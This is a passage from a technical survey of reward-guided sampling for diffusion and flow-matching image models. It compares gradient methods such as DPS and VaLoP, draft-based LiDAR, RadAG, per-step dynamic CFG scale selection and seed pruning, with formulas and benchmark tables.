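z_u = z̄_u + α · RMS(z̄_u − z_t) · ĝ

Here z̄_u is the next latent without guidance, RMS is the root mean square, and ĝ is the gradient rescaled to an RMS of 1. The fraction α is largest in the early steps, smaller in the middle and zero at the end, where corrections bring little benefit and can distort fine details. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, guidance with the HPSv3 register raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70. Demon, a method that searches during sampling with the original reward model, reached 9.09. Demon did better on ImageReward, raising the score from 1.18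 without steering to 1.60, compared with 1.47 for register guidance.

### Why the gradient is least accurate at high noise

Feng and colleagues push hardest when the noise is high, which is also when the gradient is hardest to estimate. Kim analyses this problem in the paper on VaLoP, short for "value gradient lookahead and pullback". The analysis starts from an exact formula for the value gradient of a flow-matching model:

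∇V(z_t) = ((1 − t) / t²) Cov[z₀, r(z₀) | z_t]

The covariance is taken over the finished samples that could follow from z_t. It measures whether samples farther from the average in a given direction tend to have higher rewards. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Moving z_t slightly in that direction makes the samples on that side of the average more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to (1 − t)/t² and to their distance from the average along that direction. The expected reward rises if the samples that gain probability have above-average rewards.

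When we substitute this gradient into the guided update, its factor (1 − t)/t² cancels the update's factor t²/(1 − t), so guidance should move the denoised estimate by λ times the covariance. Suppose the finished sample is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the reward is 1 near +1 and 0 elsewhere. The covariance is then 0.5, so with λ = 0.2, guidance should move the denoised estimate from 0 to about 0.1, toward the rewarded outcome.

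DPS doesn't steer the sample in this example because it evaluates the reward at the denoised estimate, 0, where the reward is flat and so has no gradient. The same problem occurs in image models. For example, the reward may be for a cup on the left of a table, while the denoised estimate shows one faint cup on each side. If both cups are too faint to affect the score, the gradient doesn't indicate which side is better.

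Kim shows that this is a general property of DPS. The Jacobian is itself a covariance,

D_t = ((1 − t) / t²) Cov[z₀ | z_t]

so DPS gives the exact formula with the reward replaced by r̄, its straight-line approximation at ẑ₀. The error is

g_DPS − ∇V = −((1 − t) / t²) Cov[z₀, r − r̄ | z_t]

DPS therefore misses the nonlinear part of the reward, so there is no error if the reward is linear. At low noise, the possible outcomes lie close together, and any smooth reward is nearly linear across them. At high noise, the outcomes can include quite different layouts, and a linear approximation around their average may fit the reward poorly.

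A learned value model avoids the straight-line approximation but has the training mismatch that Kim's bound measures. If q is the distribution of the training images and p that of the generator's images, a perfectly fitted model has the gradient error

g_value − ∇V = ((1 − t) / t²) (Cov_q − Cov_p)[z₀, r | z_t]

The mismatch matters mainly at high noise, as it does for the value itself. In the one-number example, suppose only 5% of the training samples are +1, while the generator produces +1 half the time. For a very noisy latent, the value model's covariance is about 0.095 instead of 0.5, so guidance has less than a fifth of the correct strength. In an image latent, guidance can also point in the wrong direction, which a larger η cannot correct.

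Kim tested the analysis on a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussian clusters, for which the exact gradient is available. The value model was trained on data in which the rewarded cluster held only 3% of the samples and was in a slightly different place. The DPS gradient pointed further from the exact one as the noise increased, and DPS packed the samples too tightly around the centre of the rewarded cluster. The value model's direction was least accurate at the highest noise, and guiding with it left too few samples in that cluster.

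Kim built the mismatch into this example, but it arises on its own in Stable Diffusion 3.5. For 16 latents in each of four noise ranges, Kim measured how a small move along each method's gradient changed the finished image's score on HPSv2, a CLIP-based preference model. Both DPS and StitchVM gained less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This alone does not prove that the gradients were wrong, because the factor (1 − t)/t² can make even the exact gradient small at high noise. Stronger evidence comes from changing the noise level at which the sampler evaluates the value model and comparing the finished images.

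### Evaluating the value one step ahead

VaLoP follows from the observation that a value model is more accurate at a less noisy latent. It evaluates the model where the sampler is heading and works out how to change the current latent:

1. Run the diffusion network on z_t and compute ẑ₀ as usual.
2. Form the lookahead latent z_s = (s/t) z_t + (1 − s/t) ẑ₀, with s = 0.6t. From t = 0.8, for example, it lies at s = 0.48.
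3. Compute the value model's gradient there, g_s = ∇V_ψ(z_s, s).
4. Pull the gradient back to the current latent: g_t = (s/t) g_s + (1 − s/t) D_tᵀ g_s.
5. Rescale g_t to the length of the value model's own gradient at z_t, take the ordinary step and add η g_t.

Step 4 is needed because g_s is the direction in which z_s should move, but the sampler can change only z_t. Part of z_s is a scaled copy of z_t and moves with it, which gives the term (s/t) g_s. The rest is the denoised estimate, and the Jacobian describes how it responds to a change in z_t. One backward pass through the diffusion network computes D_tᵀ g_s without constructing the whole matrix. Step 5 makes the comparison with StitchVM fairer because, at equal η, both methods use a correction of the same length at any given latent.

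VaLoP reduces to an older method at each extreme of s: ordinary guidance with a value model at s = t, and DPS at s = 0 if the value model matches the reward on clean latents. Lowering s reduces the mismatch between training images and generated images. But the sampler reaches z_s in one large step, which replaces all the possible continuations with a single latent. The resulting error grows as s decreases, until it equals that of DPS at s = 0. The theory does not determine the best s. Kim also cautions that the bound applies to the value and not to its gradient, whose error need not fall steadily as s decreases.

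To find the compromise, Kim varied s/t on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a standard test set. Kim used one seed per prompt and kept η fixed.

| s/t | 1 (value model only) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 (DPS form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.358 | 0.385 | 0.382 | 0.369 | 0.359 | 0.352 |

Intermediate values do clearly better than either extreme, as the analysis predicts. Kim had chosen 0.6 using separate prompts, although 0.8 scores slightly higher here. Evaluating the gradient at s = 0.6t without the pullback gives 0.365, so looking ahead accounts for 0.007 of the improvement over the value model alone, and the pullback accounts for the other 0.017.

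Some details come more from experiment than from theory. For an exact average, the Jacobian is symmetric, so transposing it makes no difference. CFG's combination of two predictions is not an exact average, and its Jacobian is strongly asymmetric. Using D_t without the transpose lowered the score to 0.368. Using the full CFG scale of 4.5 in the backward pass also gave 0.368. Kim therefore uses a backward scale of 2 for t ≥ 0.8 and 1 below that, and keeps 4.5 in the forward pass.

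### The fast variant and the main results

The backward pass through the diffusion network makes VaLoP considerably slower than guidance with StitchVM. VaLoP-Fast replaces this pass with a network, called a head, that predicts the difference between g_t and g_s from z_t, t and g_s. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the head has 410 million parameters, about a fifth of the generator's size. It reuses the output of the generator's first four blocks and consists mainly of trainable copies of the next four.

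Kim collected the training data by running VaLoP with the HPSv2 value model and recording the exact correction at eight steps of each run. The correction is linear in g_s, so Kim could also compute it for four randomly chosen gradients at each recorded latent. These extra examples train the head on how the generator responds to gradients in general, so one head can serve several rewards. Training took about four hours on one GPU. A new reward still needs its own value model and about half a day to fit a formula for the length of the correction. VaLoP computes that length with a second backward pass through the value model.

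In the main comparison, Kim generated 1024×1024-pixel images for the DrawBench prompts, using three seeds per prompt, and tuned η separately for each method and reward. The two Stable Diffusion models used 100 steps, and FLUX.1-dev, another open image model, used 28. The table gives HPSv2 scores for the runs that also used HPSv2 as the reward.

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
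|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| DPS | 0.361 | 0.349 | 0.320 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.314 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.371 | 0.328 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.333 |

On the Medium model, all four gradients bring large gains, and VaLoP's gain is a fifth larger than StitchVM's. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain these results. VaLoP also beat DPS and StitchVM on the target reward in the other eight combinations of model and reward, including an aesthetic score and CLIP. VaLoP-Fast's lead over VaLoP on the Medium model comes from a stronger push (η = 450 instead of 300), not a better gradient. In a run with one seed at η = 300, VaLoP-Fast scored 0.378.

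In a separate test on 512×512-pixel images, VaLoP outscored StitchVM even with a weaker push, so a stronger push does not explain its lead. VaLoP scored 0.428 at η = 150, the lowest strength that Kim tried, while StitchVM scored 0.402 at η = 200 and 0.417 at both 400 and 800.

HPSv2 was used both to guide the samples and to score them, so these scores mainly show how well each method raises the evaluator's score. On the Medium model, VaLoP also improved two measures that were not used for guidance, raising PickScore, another preference model, from 22.65 to 23.77 and GenEval from 0.694 to 0.726. However, GenEval fell under StitchVM.

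Kim also guided robot controllers that generate actions by flow matching, using a critic's estimate of success as the reward. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, VaLoP raised the average success rate from 61.4% to 66.3%, and VaLoP-Fast raised it to 67.0%. The best earlier gradient methods reached 65.7%, so the differences are small, and Kim chose each method's strength on the same tasks used to evaluate it.

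### LiDAR: guidance from finished drafts

LiDAR, the method of Kim, Shin and colleagues, estimates the direction of higher reward without any backpropagation. It first generates rough finished samples, or drafts, for the prompt and then uses them to steer a new sample:

1. Generate n drafts z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ⁿ⁾ with only a few denoising steps each, and compute the reward r_i of each finished image.
2. Start a new sample from a fresh seed and denoise it with the full number of steps.
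3. At each step, weight every draft by how likely it would be to turn into the current latent if noise were added: w_i ∝ exp(−‖z_t − α_t z⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2σ_t²)).
4. Compute a second set of weights that includes the reward: w_i^r ∝ w_i exp(λ r_i).
5. Move the denoised estimate by Σ_i (w_i^r − w_i) z⁽ⁱ⁾, multiplied by a strength that the user sets.

Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the difference in step 5 is the weighted average of the drafts with the reward included minus the weighted average without it. For small λ, this difference equals λ times the covariance between the drafts and their rewards, which also appears in Kim's analysis of VaLoP. LiDAR estimates it from whole images, so the reward model never has to score a blurred average. The reward also doesn't need to be differentiable. The formula is exact with unlimited drafts from the original model, even for large λ.

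In practice there are few drafts and λ is very large. The researchers used λ = 5,000 with ImageReward, so a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a draft's weight by e⁵⁰. At high noise, where the distances in step 3 matter least, nearly all of the reward-based weight goes to the best draft, and the new sample moves toward it. At low noise the distances dominate, both sets of weights concentrate on the nearest draft, and the guidance fades. As tested, LiDAR therefore works more like choosing a good rough composition and rendering it again with more care than like estimating the value gradient.

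This works well on the models the researchers tested, using ImageReward for guidance and GenEval as the main independent test. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LiDAR with 50 five-step drafts raised GenEval from 0.426 to 0.478. Even three drafts of three steps each raised it to 0.439. Universal Guidance, which differentiates the reward of the denoised estimate as DPS does, lowered it to 0.355, while DATE, a newer gradient method that also adjusts the text embedding, raised it to 0.438. On the larger SDXL model, LiDAR raised GenEval from 0.545 to 0.585 with 50 eight-step drafts and to 0.598 with 100 drafts from a one-step model. DATE reached 0.570.

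Part of the original argument for guidance doesn't apply to LiDAR, because LiDAR discards its drafts after using them. However, the drafts take little compute to generate, and all the images for one prompt can share them. Neither paper compares LiDAR with VaLoP, and the two teams used different generators and rewards, so we can't tell from their results which method is better.

### RadAG: differentiating only the last blocks

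*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) keeps the reward gradient but shortens its path through the generator. Like CFG, it compares a normal prediction with a worse one and moves away from the latter. CFG gets the worse prediction by leaving out the prompt, while RadAG gets it by changing the network's attention in a way that lowers the reward.

Attention logits are the numbers that determine how much information each token takes from every other token. At each step, RadAG decodes and scores the denoised estimate, then backpropagates only as far as the attention logits of one late block. It shifts these logits in the direction that lowers the score and reruns the network from that block onward to obtain a prediction v_adv. The guided velocity is

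v̂ = v_θ + w (v_θ − v_adv)

where w sets the strength. If the shift is small, the reward of the denoised estimate rises by about w times the amount that it fell in the worse prediction.

Jeon and Kim tested RadAG on FLUX.2-klein-4B, an image model, with four sampling steps and no CFG. On 5,000 MS-COCO captions, RadAG guided by PickScore raised the PickScore from 22.89 to 25.29. DPS reached 23.03, and NoiseTilt, which adds the reward gradient through the sampler's noise, reached 24.95. The baselines kept their original settings, which may not suit a four-step sampler, so part of the gap to DPS may come from tuning.

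Stopping the gradient earlier raised RadAG's PickScore, from 24.51 when it backpropagated through the last 13 of the network's 25 blocks to 25.00 with the last seven and 25.29 with the last four. Using only the last four also required the least compute. The logits do not seem essential, since applying the same method to the attention layer's output gave a slightly higher score of 25.43.

RadAG still evaluates the reward at the denoised estimate, so it shares DPS's weakness at high noise. A model that finishes an image in four steps has to produce fairly sharp estimates early, so this weakness may matter less for such a model. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with CFG, RadAG ranked second on PickScore, behind FreeDoM, a relative of DPS that backpropagates through the whole network and repeats the guided step at some noise levels.

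## Steering one sample by choosing the guidance scale at each step

A sampler can also improve a single seed without the evaluator's gradient by preparing several versions of the next latent, scoring each one and keeping the best. The evaluator only has to rank them correctly. In dynamic CFG, Papalampidi and colleagues make each version with a different CFG scale. Developers usually set one scale for every prompt and every step, although prompts differ in how much guidance they need. A sign with particular words on it may need a high scale, but the same scale can oversaturate a simple landscape.

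### Five candidates from one pair of predictions

On the Stable Diffusion variants, each step of dynamic CFG proceeds as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network on z_t with the prompt and with the empty prompt, as ordinary CFG does.
2. Combine the two predictions five times, at scales of 1, 3, 7.5, 11 and 15.
3. Take the ordinary denoising step with each combination, which gives five candidates for the next latent.
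4. Score the candidates with one or more evaluators that take noisy latents as input.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest score, discard the other four and continue from there.

Steps 2 and 3 only add and multiply arrays that the network has already produced, so five candidates need the same NFE as one. Scoring them adds about 1% to the arithmetic of a run on the larger variant.

The candidates all lie on a straight line. Let d = ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅) be the difference that the prompt makes. For a flow-matching model, the candidate at scale s is

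z_u(s) = z_u(0) − s · ((t − u) / (1 − t)) · d

The evaluator therefore determines only how far the latent moves along d. Gradient guidance can move a latent in any direction, including directions that raise the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors. Dynamic CFG can exploit these errors less, because every candidate is a latent that ordinary CFG would have produced from z_t at some scale.

The candidates also share a seed and a history, so differences in their noise barely affect the comparison. But they are much more alike than images from different seeds. At t = 0.5, with steps of 0.02, raising the scale from 7.5 to 11 changes the next latent by only 0.14 d. In DeepMind's selection tests, the alignment evaluator was useful after a quarter of the steps, but those tests compared different seeds, so they don't show that it can rank candidates this similar.

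### Weighting several evaluators

Using only one evaluator can worsen qualities it doesn't measure. For the prompt "the panda waves to the koala bear", the discriminator improved the panda's fur, but the koala disappeared. For another prompt, which specified a tiger with glasses, the alignment evaluator added the glasses, but the result looked pasted together.

Papalampidi and colleagues therefore combine the scores, with weights that change during sampling:

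E(s) = Σ_k w_k e_k(s), with w_k = (e_k − e_k′) / e_k′

Here e_k(s) is evaluator k's score for the candidate at scale s, e_k is its score at the current step, and e_k′ is its score at the previous step. The weight is thus the relative change in the score. The reasoning is that a score changes most while the property it measures is forming, which is also when the choice of scale can affect that property.

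The formula gives each evaluator one weight per step but doesn't specify which candidate supplies e_k. This example uses the candidate at the default scale of 7.5, with invented scores. Suppose the previous latent scored 0.25 for alignment and 0.40 for quality. The default candidate scores 0.26 and 0.48, increases of 4% and 20%, so the weights are 0.04 and 0.20.

| Scale | Alignment | Quality | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
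|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 7.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.106 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.104 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.097 |

With the alignment evaluator alone, the sampler would choose a guidance scale of 15, and with a plain sum of the scores it would choose 11. The adaptive weights make quality count five times as much as alignment at this step, so the sampler chooses 3.

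Another reading is that each candidate gets a separate weight, computed from its own score. Each evaluator would then contribute e(e − e′)/e′, which is close to e − e′ when scores change little between steps, so the sampler would choose nearly the same scales as with a plain sum. That is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of adaptive weighting in the tests below, so a shared weight is the more plausible reading.

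The rule as written also needs safeguards. If a score has fallen since the last step, its weight is negative, and the sampler favors candidates that do worse on that evaluator. A discriminator's log odds can pass through zero, where the weight becomes meaninglessly large. The weights also change if a score drifts with the noise level.

### Automatic tests on the large latent diffusion model

Papalampidi and colleagues compared dynamic CFG with gradient guidance and with fixed schedules on their larger Stable Diffusion variant. The default was a constant scale of 7.5, the best single value they found. The fixed schedules included the limited interval from Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels, and the annealing schedule from Seyedmorteza Sadat and colleagues. They also took the mean and median of their dynamic schedules over all prompts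 and applied each to every prompt. Higher Gecko scores and lower FID are better.

| Method | Evaluator or schedule | Gecko score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default CFG | Constant 7.5 | 43.8 | 25.6 |
| Gradient guidance | Alignment | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| Gradient guidance | Quality | 44.6 | 25.5 |
| Gradient guidance | Both | 45.3 | 25.5 |
| Fixed schedule | Limited interval | 43.0 | 26.1 |
| Fixed schedule | Annealing | 47.0 | 28.9 |
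| Fixed schedule | Mean of dynamic CFG | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| Fixed schedule | Median of dynamic CFG | 45.8 | 26.0 |
| Dynamic CFG | Alignment | 45.5 | 26.4 |
| Dynamic CFG | Quality | 44.0 | 24.8 |
| Dynamic CFG | Both, fixed weights | 45.0 | 25.4 |
| Dynamic CFG | Both, adaptive weights | 47.2 | 24.8 |

Dynamic CFG with adaptive weights has the highest Gecko score and ties for the lowest FID. The annealing schedule nearly matches its alignment but makes FID much worse.

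Dynamic CFG clearly beats gradient guidance only with adaptive weights, as shown in the last row, and the researchers report no gradient run that uses them. With the alignment evaluator alone, gradient guidance has a better Gecko score, 46.1 to 45.5, and a better FID. With both evaluators and fixed weights, dynamic CFG is 0.3 points worse on alignment and 0.1 better on FID. The table therefore supports the weighting rule more strongly than it supports choosing scales over following gradients.

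Using the mean schedule for every prompt shows how much of the gain comes from the schedules' general shape and how much from adapting them to each sample. The mean schedule keeps 2.7 of the 3.4 points that dynamic CFG gains on the Gecko score, so most of the alignment gain comes from using one better schedule for all prompts. But it raises FID to 26.8, which is worse than the default. On this model, adapting the scale to each sample mainly allows better alignment without a loss of realism.

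The FID gain of 0.8 is small, and both FID and the discriminator's training use MS-COCO images. Baselines also vary between tests. The same model's FID without selection was 29.2 in the selection test, so small differences between methods are meaningful only within one table.

### Human comparisons on Imagen 3

For Imagen 3, Papalampidi and colleagues extended the search to 24 scales and replaced the discriminator with the preference reward. Sixty people from an internal crowdsourcing pool compared images from dynamic CFG side by side with images from the default sampler. Each pair received two or three ratings on average. On Gecko and GenAI-Bench, two varied sets of prompts, raters chose the image they preferred overall. They judged the lettering on MARIO-eval and the number of objects on GeckoNum.

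Raters could also choose neither image. The researchers took these ties into account but don't give the formula. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, 50% means no difference. The table shows each method's win rate against the default, in percent. "Specialised" means the text-rendering evaluator on MARIO-eval and the counting evaluator on GeckoNum.

| Schedule or evaluators | Gecko | GenAI-Bench | GeckoNum | MARIO-eval |
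|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited interval | 27.9 | 33.1 | 46.6 | 19.6 |
| Annealing | 46.4 | 34.4 | 50.8 | 42.7 |
| Dynamic, alignment | 50.9 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| Dynamic, preference | 52.1 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Dynamic, alignment + preference | 53.6 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| Dynamic, specialised | – | – | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Dynamic, specialised + alignment | – | – | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Dynamic, specialised + preference | – | – | 54.1 | 55.5 |

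Papalampidi and colleagues mark several wins as significant at the 95% level, including 52.1% on Gecko, 53.8% on GenAI-Bench, and all three results with the counting evaluator. They also describe the improvement from the text-rendering evaluator as significant.

In a separate test on the Gecko prompts, the researchers compared dynamic CFG with FK steering, Singhal and colleagues' particle resampling method, run with four particles. FK steering won 50.7% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 52.5%, so neither method was clearly better. If the same margin of 1.8 points applied to the other results, 53.6% on Gecko would be clearly above 50% and 52.1% just above it, but 50.9% for the alignment evaluator alone could be chance.

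The specialised evaluators add little. On lettering, combining the text-rendering evaluator with the preference reward wins 55.5% of comparisons, only 0.8 points more than the two general evaluators. On counting, adding the counting evaluator to the preference reward gains 0.3 points over the preference reward alone. Alone, each specialised evaluator does worse than the preference reward.

Both fixed schedules have low win rates on most of the prompt sets. The researchers conclude that rules from one model don't carry over to another, and the results support this because the researchers reused the schedules they had applied to the Stable Diffusion variant. A fixed schedule made for Imagen 3 might still work well.

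Tuning can matter a lot. In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) tuned the limited interval for their own 1.05-billion-parameter image model. Tuning lowered FID from 31.1 to 25.0, with only a slight loss of alignment. The table doesn't include a human test of the averaged dynamic schedule on Imagen 3, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

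### What the chosen schedules look like

On the large Stable Diffusion variant, the alignment evaluator favours high guidance scales throughout sampling, while the discriminator favours low ones. With fixed weights, the alignment evaluator largely determines the schedule. With adaptive weights, the median scale follows an arc and avoids extreme values at the beginning and end. Earlier work on hand-made schedules found a similar shape.

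Imagen 3's median schedule again has strong guidance in the early steps when the alignment evaluator is used, but it does not follow the same arc when that evaluator is combined with the preference reward.

The schedules also vary with the task. Prompts that ask for lettering get higher scales, especially in the last steps, when the letters become legible. The limited interval switches guidance off for those steps, which helps explain why it won only 19.6% of comparisons on MARIO-eval. Counting prompts get lower scales at the start. Papalampidi and colleagues suggest that weak early guidance lets the model depart from its standard arrangements of objects and so vary how many it produces. Both fixed schedules do best on counting, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

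When the Gecko images were ranked by average guidance scale, creative or simple prompts tended to receive weak guidance, and prompts that asked for exact text or several subjects tended to receive strong guidance. The images with the lowest scales included a pop-art Mona Lisa and a thin white line drawn in the sand. Those with the highest included the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" in a serif font, and a scene with a peacock, a panda and a jellyfish.

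### The limits of a greedy choice

Dynamic CFG is greedy because it takes the best-scoring candidate at each step without checking where that choice leads. This could not make the finished sample's reward lower than it would be without steering if the default scale were always among the candidates and each score were exactly the reward the sampler would reach by continuing from that latent at the default scale. At every step, the chosen candidate would then score at least as high as the default one, though a better sequence of scales might still exist. The alignment evaluator's score, however, is only a rough substitute for that reward.

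In the automatic tests, choosing scales by the alignment evaluator alone gives a lower final alignment score (45.5) than choosing them by alignment and quality together (47.2). Taking the most aligned latent at every step is evidently not the best way to get an aligned image.

To check how much greedy selection loses, the researchers tried beam search on Imagen 3. It keeps the two best latents at each step, expands each at a range of guidance scales, and keeps the best two results. This doubles the NFE and raised the Gecko score only from 73.1 to 73.7. They conclude that greedy selection is the better tradeoff, which is fair for a beam of two. But like greedy selection, beam search discards latents based on their immediate score, and the two it keeps may be near-copies that differ only in one recent choice of scale. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the greedy schedule is close to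 the best one.

*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), which studies diffusion models that generate text, makes the same objection that methods of this kind react to momentary signals and don't learn a policy for the final objective. It uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward given only when the text is finished. This requires a training run for each task, which dynamic CFG doesn't need once its evaluators exist.

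### One number for the whole image

At each step, dynamic CFG applies one scale to the whole image, although different parts may need different scales. If a prompt asks for a shop sign under an evening sky, for example, the lettering may need strong guidance and the sky weak guidance.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajCFG*, give each token its own scale. Their method uses no evaluator and adds no NFE. It compares the directions of the guided velocity at a token in the last two completed steps. If q is the cosine of the angle between them, the scale is

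s = s_min + (s_max − s_min) · min(1, (1 − q) / (1 − ρ))

so a token whose prediction is still changing direction gets stronger guidance. With their settings for the video model Wan2.1-1.3B (s_min = 5, s_max = 10 and ρ = 0.95), a turn of about 13 degrees gives a scale of 7.5. The full method also mixes in a comparison over a longer interval.

To measure the value of giving each token its own scale, they averaged the scales over all tokens at each step and applied that average to every token. They also tested a fixed schedule averaged over a set of calibration samples. The scores are totals on VBench, a standard set of tests for video generators.

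| Guidance | Wan2.1-1.3B | Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant scale | 80.98 | 81.21 |
| Fixed averaged schedule | 81.78 | 83.08 |
| One adaptive scale per step | 81.87 | 82.85 |
| One adaptive scale per token | 82.32 | 83.35 |

Using a separate scale for each token scores 0.45 and 0.50 points higher than using one adaptive scale for all of them. Shuffling the scales among the tokens removes this advantage, so it matters which token gets which scale. One adaptive scale per step does no better overall than the fixed schedule, whereas adaptation clearly helped in DeepMind's test. The two methods use different signals, and an evaluator may provide more information about a sample than changes in velocity do.

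Pokle and colleagues also found little to gain from adjusting a single scale. They trained a small network to predict the scale from the time, the prompt and a few statistics of the noisy latent. During training, a discriminator compared guided latents with noised real images, and a CLIP reward encouraged agreement with the prompt. On the 1.05-billion-parameter model, the learned schedule raised the CLIP score from 0.3063 to 0.3068 and HPSv2 from 0.285 to 0.286 compared with a constant scale, but FID worsened from 31.1 to 31.7. Without the latent statistics, the network reached an FID of 28.0 but lost the gain in CLIP score.

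The human results on Imagen 3 are similar in size. Raters favoured dynamic CFG with a win rate of 53.6%, a difference that few users would notice on a single image, though it may still be worth the extra 1% of computation. The method also needs both CFG predictions. A model that runs without CFG, as many few-step models do, would have to make a second prediction at every step, which doubles the NFE.

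Dynamic CFG also never replaces the seed. If the early steps lead to a poor composition at every available guidance scale, the sampler can only choose the least bad version. Papalampidi and colleagues consider their method compatible with rejecting bad seeds, which gives the sampler a different starting point.

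## Drawing many seeds and rejecting the poor ones

A deterministic sampler always produces the same image from a given seed, so selection methods can choose among seeds without changing the denoising steps.

Selecting among seeds works with any reward that can rank samples, including an object detector, a physical simulation or a person's choice. It needs no gradient, so it requires no backward pass, and it returns only images that the model would have made from the same seeds without the evaluator. Unlike gradient guidance, it cannot push a latent toward states that the evaluator overrates, but it can still pick an overrated image from the candidates.

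Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, applied selection to seeds and also to different rewordings of a prompt, all with the same seed. The main drawback of selection is that it cannot improve on the best candidate.

### Best-of-N and its diminishing returns

Best-of-N generates an image from every seed before choosing one, so it takes N times the computation of generating a single image. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gain depends only on N and on how much the rewards vary.

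| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best reward, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 3.17 |

The first three extra samples raise the expected reward by 1.03 standard deviations, and the next twelve add only 0.74. If a generator's images for a prompt are all about equally good, drawing more samples helps little, however many are drawn.

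The KL row shows how far best-of-N moves from the model's own distribution p. Let u be the fraction of the model's samples that score lower than x. For x to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples can be the winner, so the distribution of the returned image is

q(x) = N u^(N−1) p(x)

No image becomes more than N times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the returned images, or log N + (N − 1) E[log u]. For the winner, E[log u] = −1/N, which gives

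KL(q ‖ p) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact when no two images tie. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound.

The reward-tilted distribution has the highest expected reward of all distributions at a given KL divergence from the model. For normally distributed rewards, it raises the mean by √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 1.13 at the divergence of best-of-four and 1.92 at that of best-of-16. Best-of-N achieves over 90% of both increases, so the main thing to improve is the amount of computation it uses.

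### What early rejection costs

A sampler can save computation by stopping the poor seeds partway. Running N seeds for a fraction f of the steps costs Nf full samples. Each of the K seeds that the sampler keeps then needs the remaining 1 − f, so the total is

cost = Nf + K(1 − f)

Running four seeds for 25% of the steps and then finishing only one takes as many steps as 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 full samples, instead of 4. This count excludes decoding and scoring. In DeepMind's selection test, using a CLIP model to score the denoised estimates after 25% of the steps gave most of the improvement available from selecting among finished images.

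Developers can also use the saved compute to try more seeds. With enough compute for four full samples, a sampler that drops all but one seed 25% of the way through sampling can start with 13. If the early scores ranked the seeds perfectly, the expected reward would be 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for best-of-four.

Real early scores are less accurate. Suppose that, among seeds for one prompt, the early score and the final reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The seed with the best early score then has an expected reward 1.67ρ standard deviations above the mean, so early rejection beats best-of-four only if ρ is above 0.62. A sampler that keeps several seeds and scores them again at the end can work with a less accurate early score, but it must start with fewer seeds.

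### Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona's method, Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP), makes two cuts. For a budget of B full samples, it works as follows:

1. Draw 2B seeds and run them for the first quarter of the steps.
2. Decode the denoised estimates, score them with an ordinary reward model and keep the best B.
3. Run these to the halfway point, score them again and keep the best B/2.
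4. Finish the remaining samples and return the one with the highest reward.

The three stages use B/2, B/4 and B/4, for a total of B. With B = 4, the sampler starts with eight seeds, cuts them to four and finishes two. PSP starts with twice as many seeds as best-of-N for the same number of denoising steps.

Guimarães and Perona tested PSP on the 553 GenEval prompts, using ImageReward as the reward. They also asked 249 people whether the images matched their prompts, collecting three ratings per image. The last column shows the share of images that a majority judged to match.

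| Model | Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | One sample | −0.159 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| SD 1.5 | Best-of-four | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| SD 1.5 | PSP, B = 4 | 0.827 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| SDXL | One sample | 0.431 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| SDXL | Best-of-four | 1.098 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| SDXL | PSP, B = 4 | 1.224 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| SD 3.5 Large | One sample | 1.045 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
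| SD 3.5 Large | Best-of-four | 1.336 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
| SD 3.5 Large | PSP, B = 4 | 1.380 | 0.747 | 0.841 |

Most of the improvement comes from selection. On SDXL, best-of-four raises GenEval by 10 points and PSP adds another 1.6. On SD 3.5 Large, the newest of the three models, the two tie on GenEval. Raters favoured PSP on every model, but with 553 images per method a three-point lead could be chance, so the agreement across the three models is better evidence than the result on any one. PSP also matched or beat six other search methods on GenEval, including FK steering.

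Decoding and scoring the early estimates takes extra time. On one H200 GPU, PSP took 13% longer than best-of-four on SD 1.5, 10% longer on SDXL and 5% longer on SD 3.5. Finishing all eight seeds would have taken nearly twice as long as best-of-four. PSP also needs more memory because it starts with more samples at once. On SDXL, peak memory use rose from 8.3 to 13.3 GiB.

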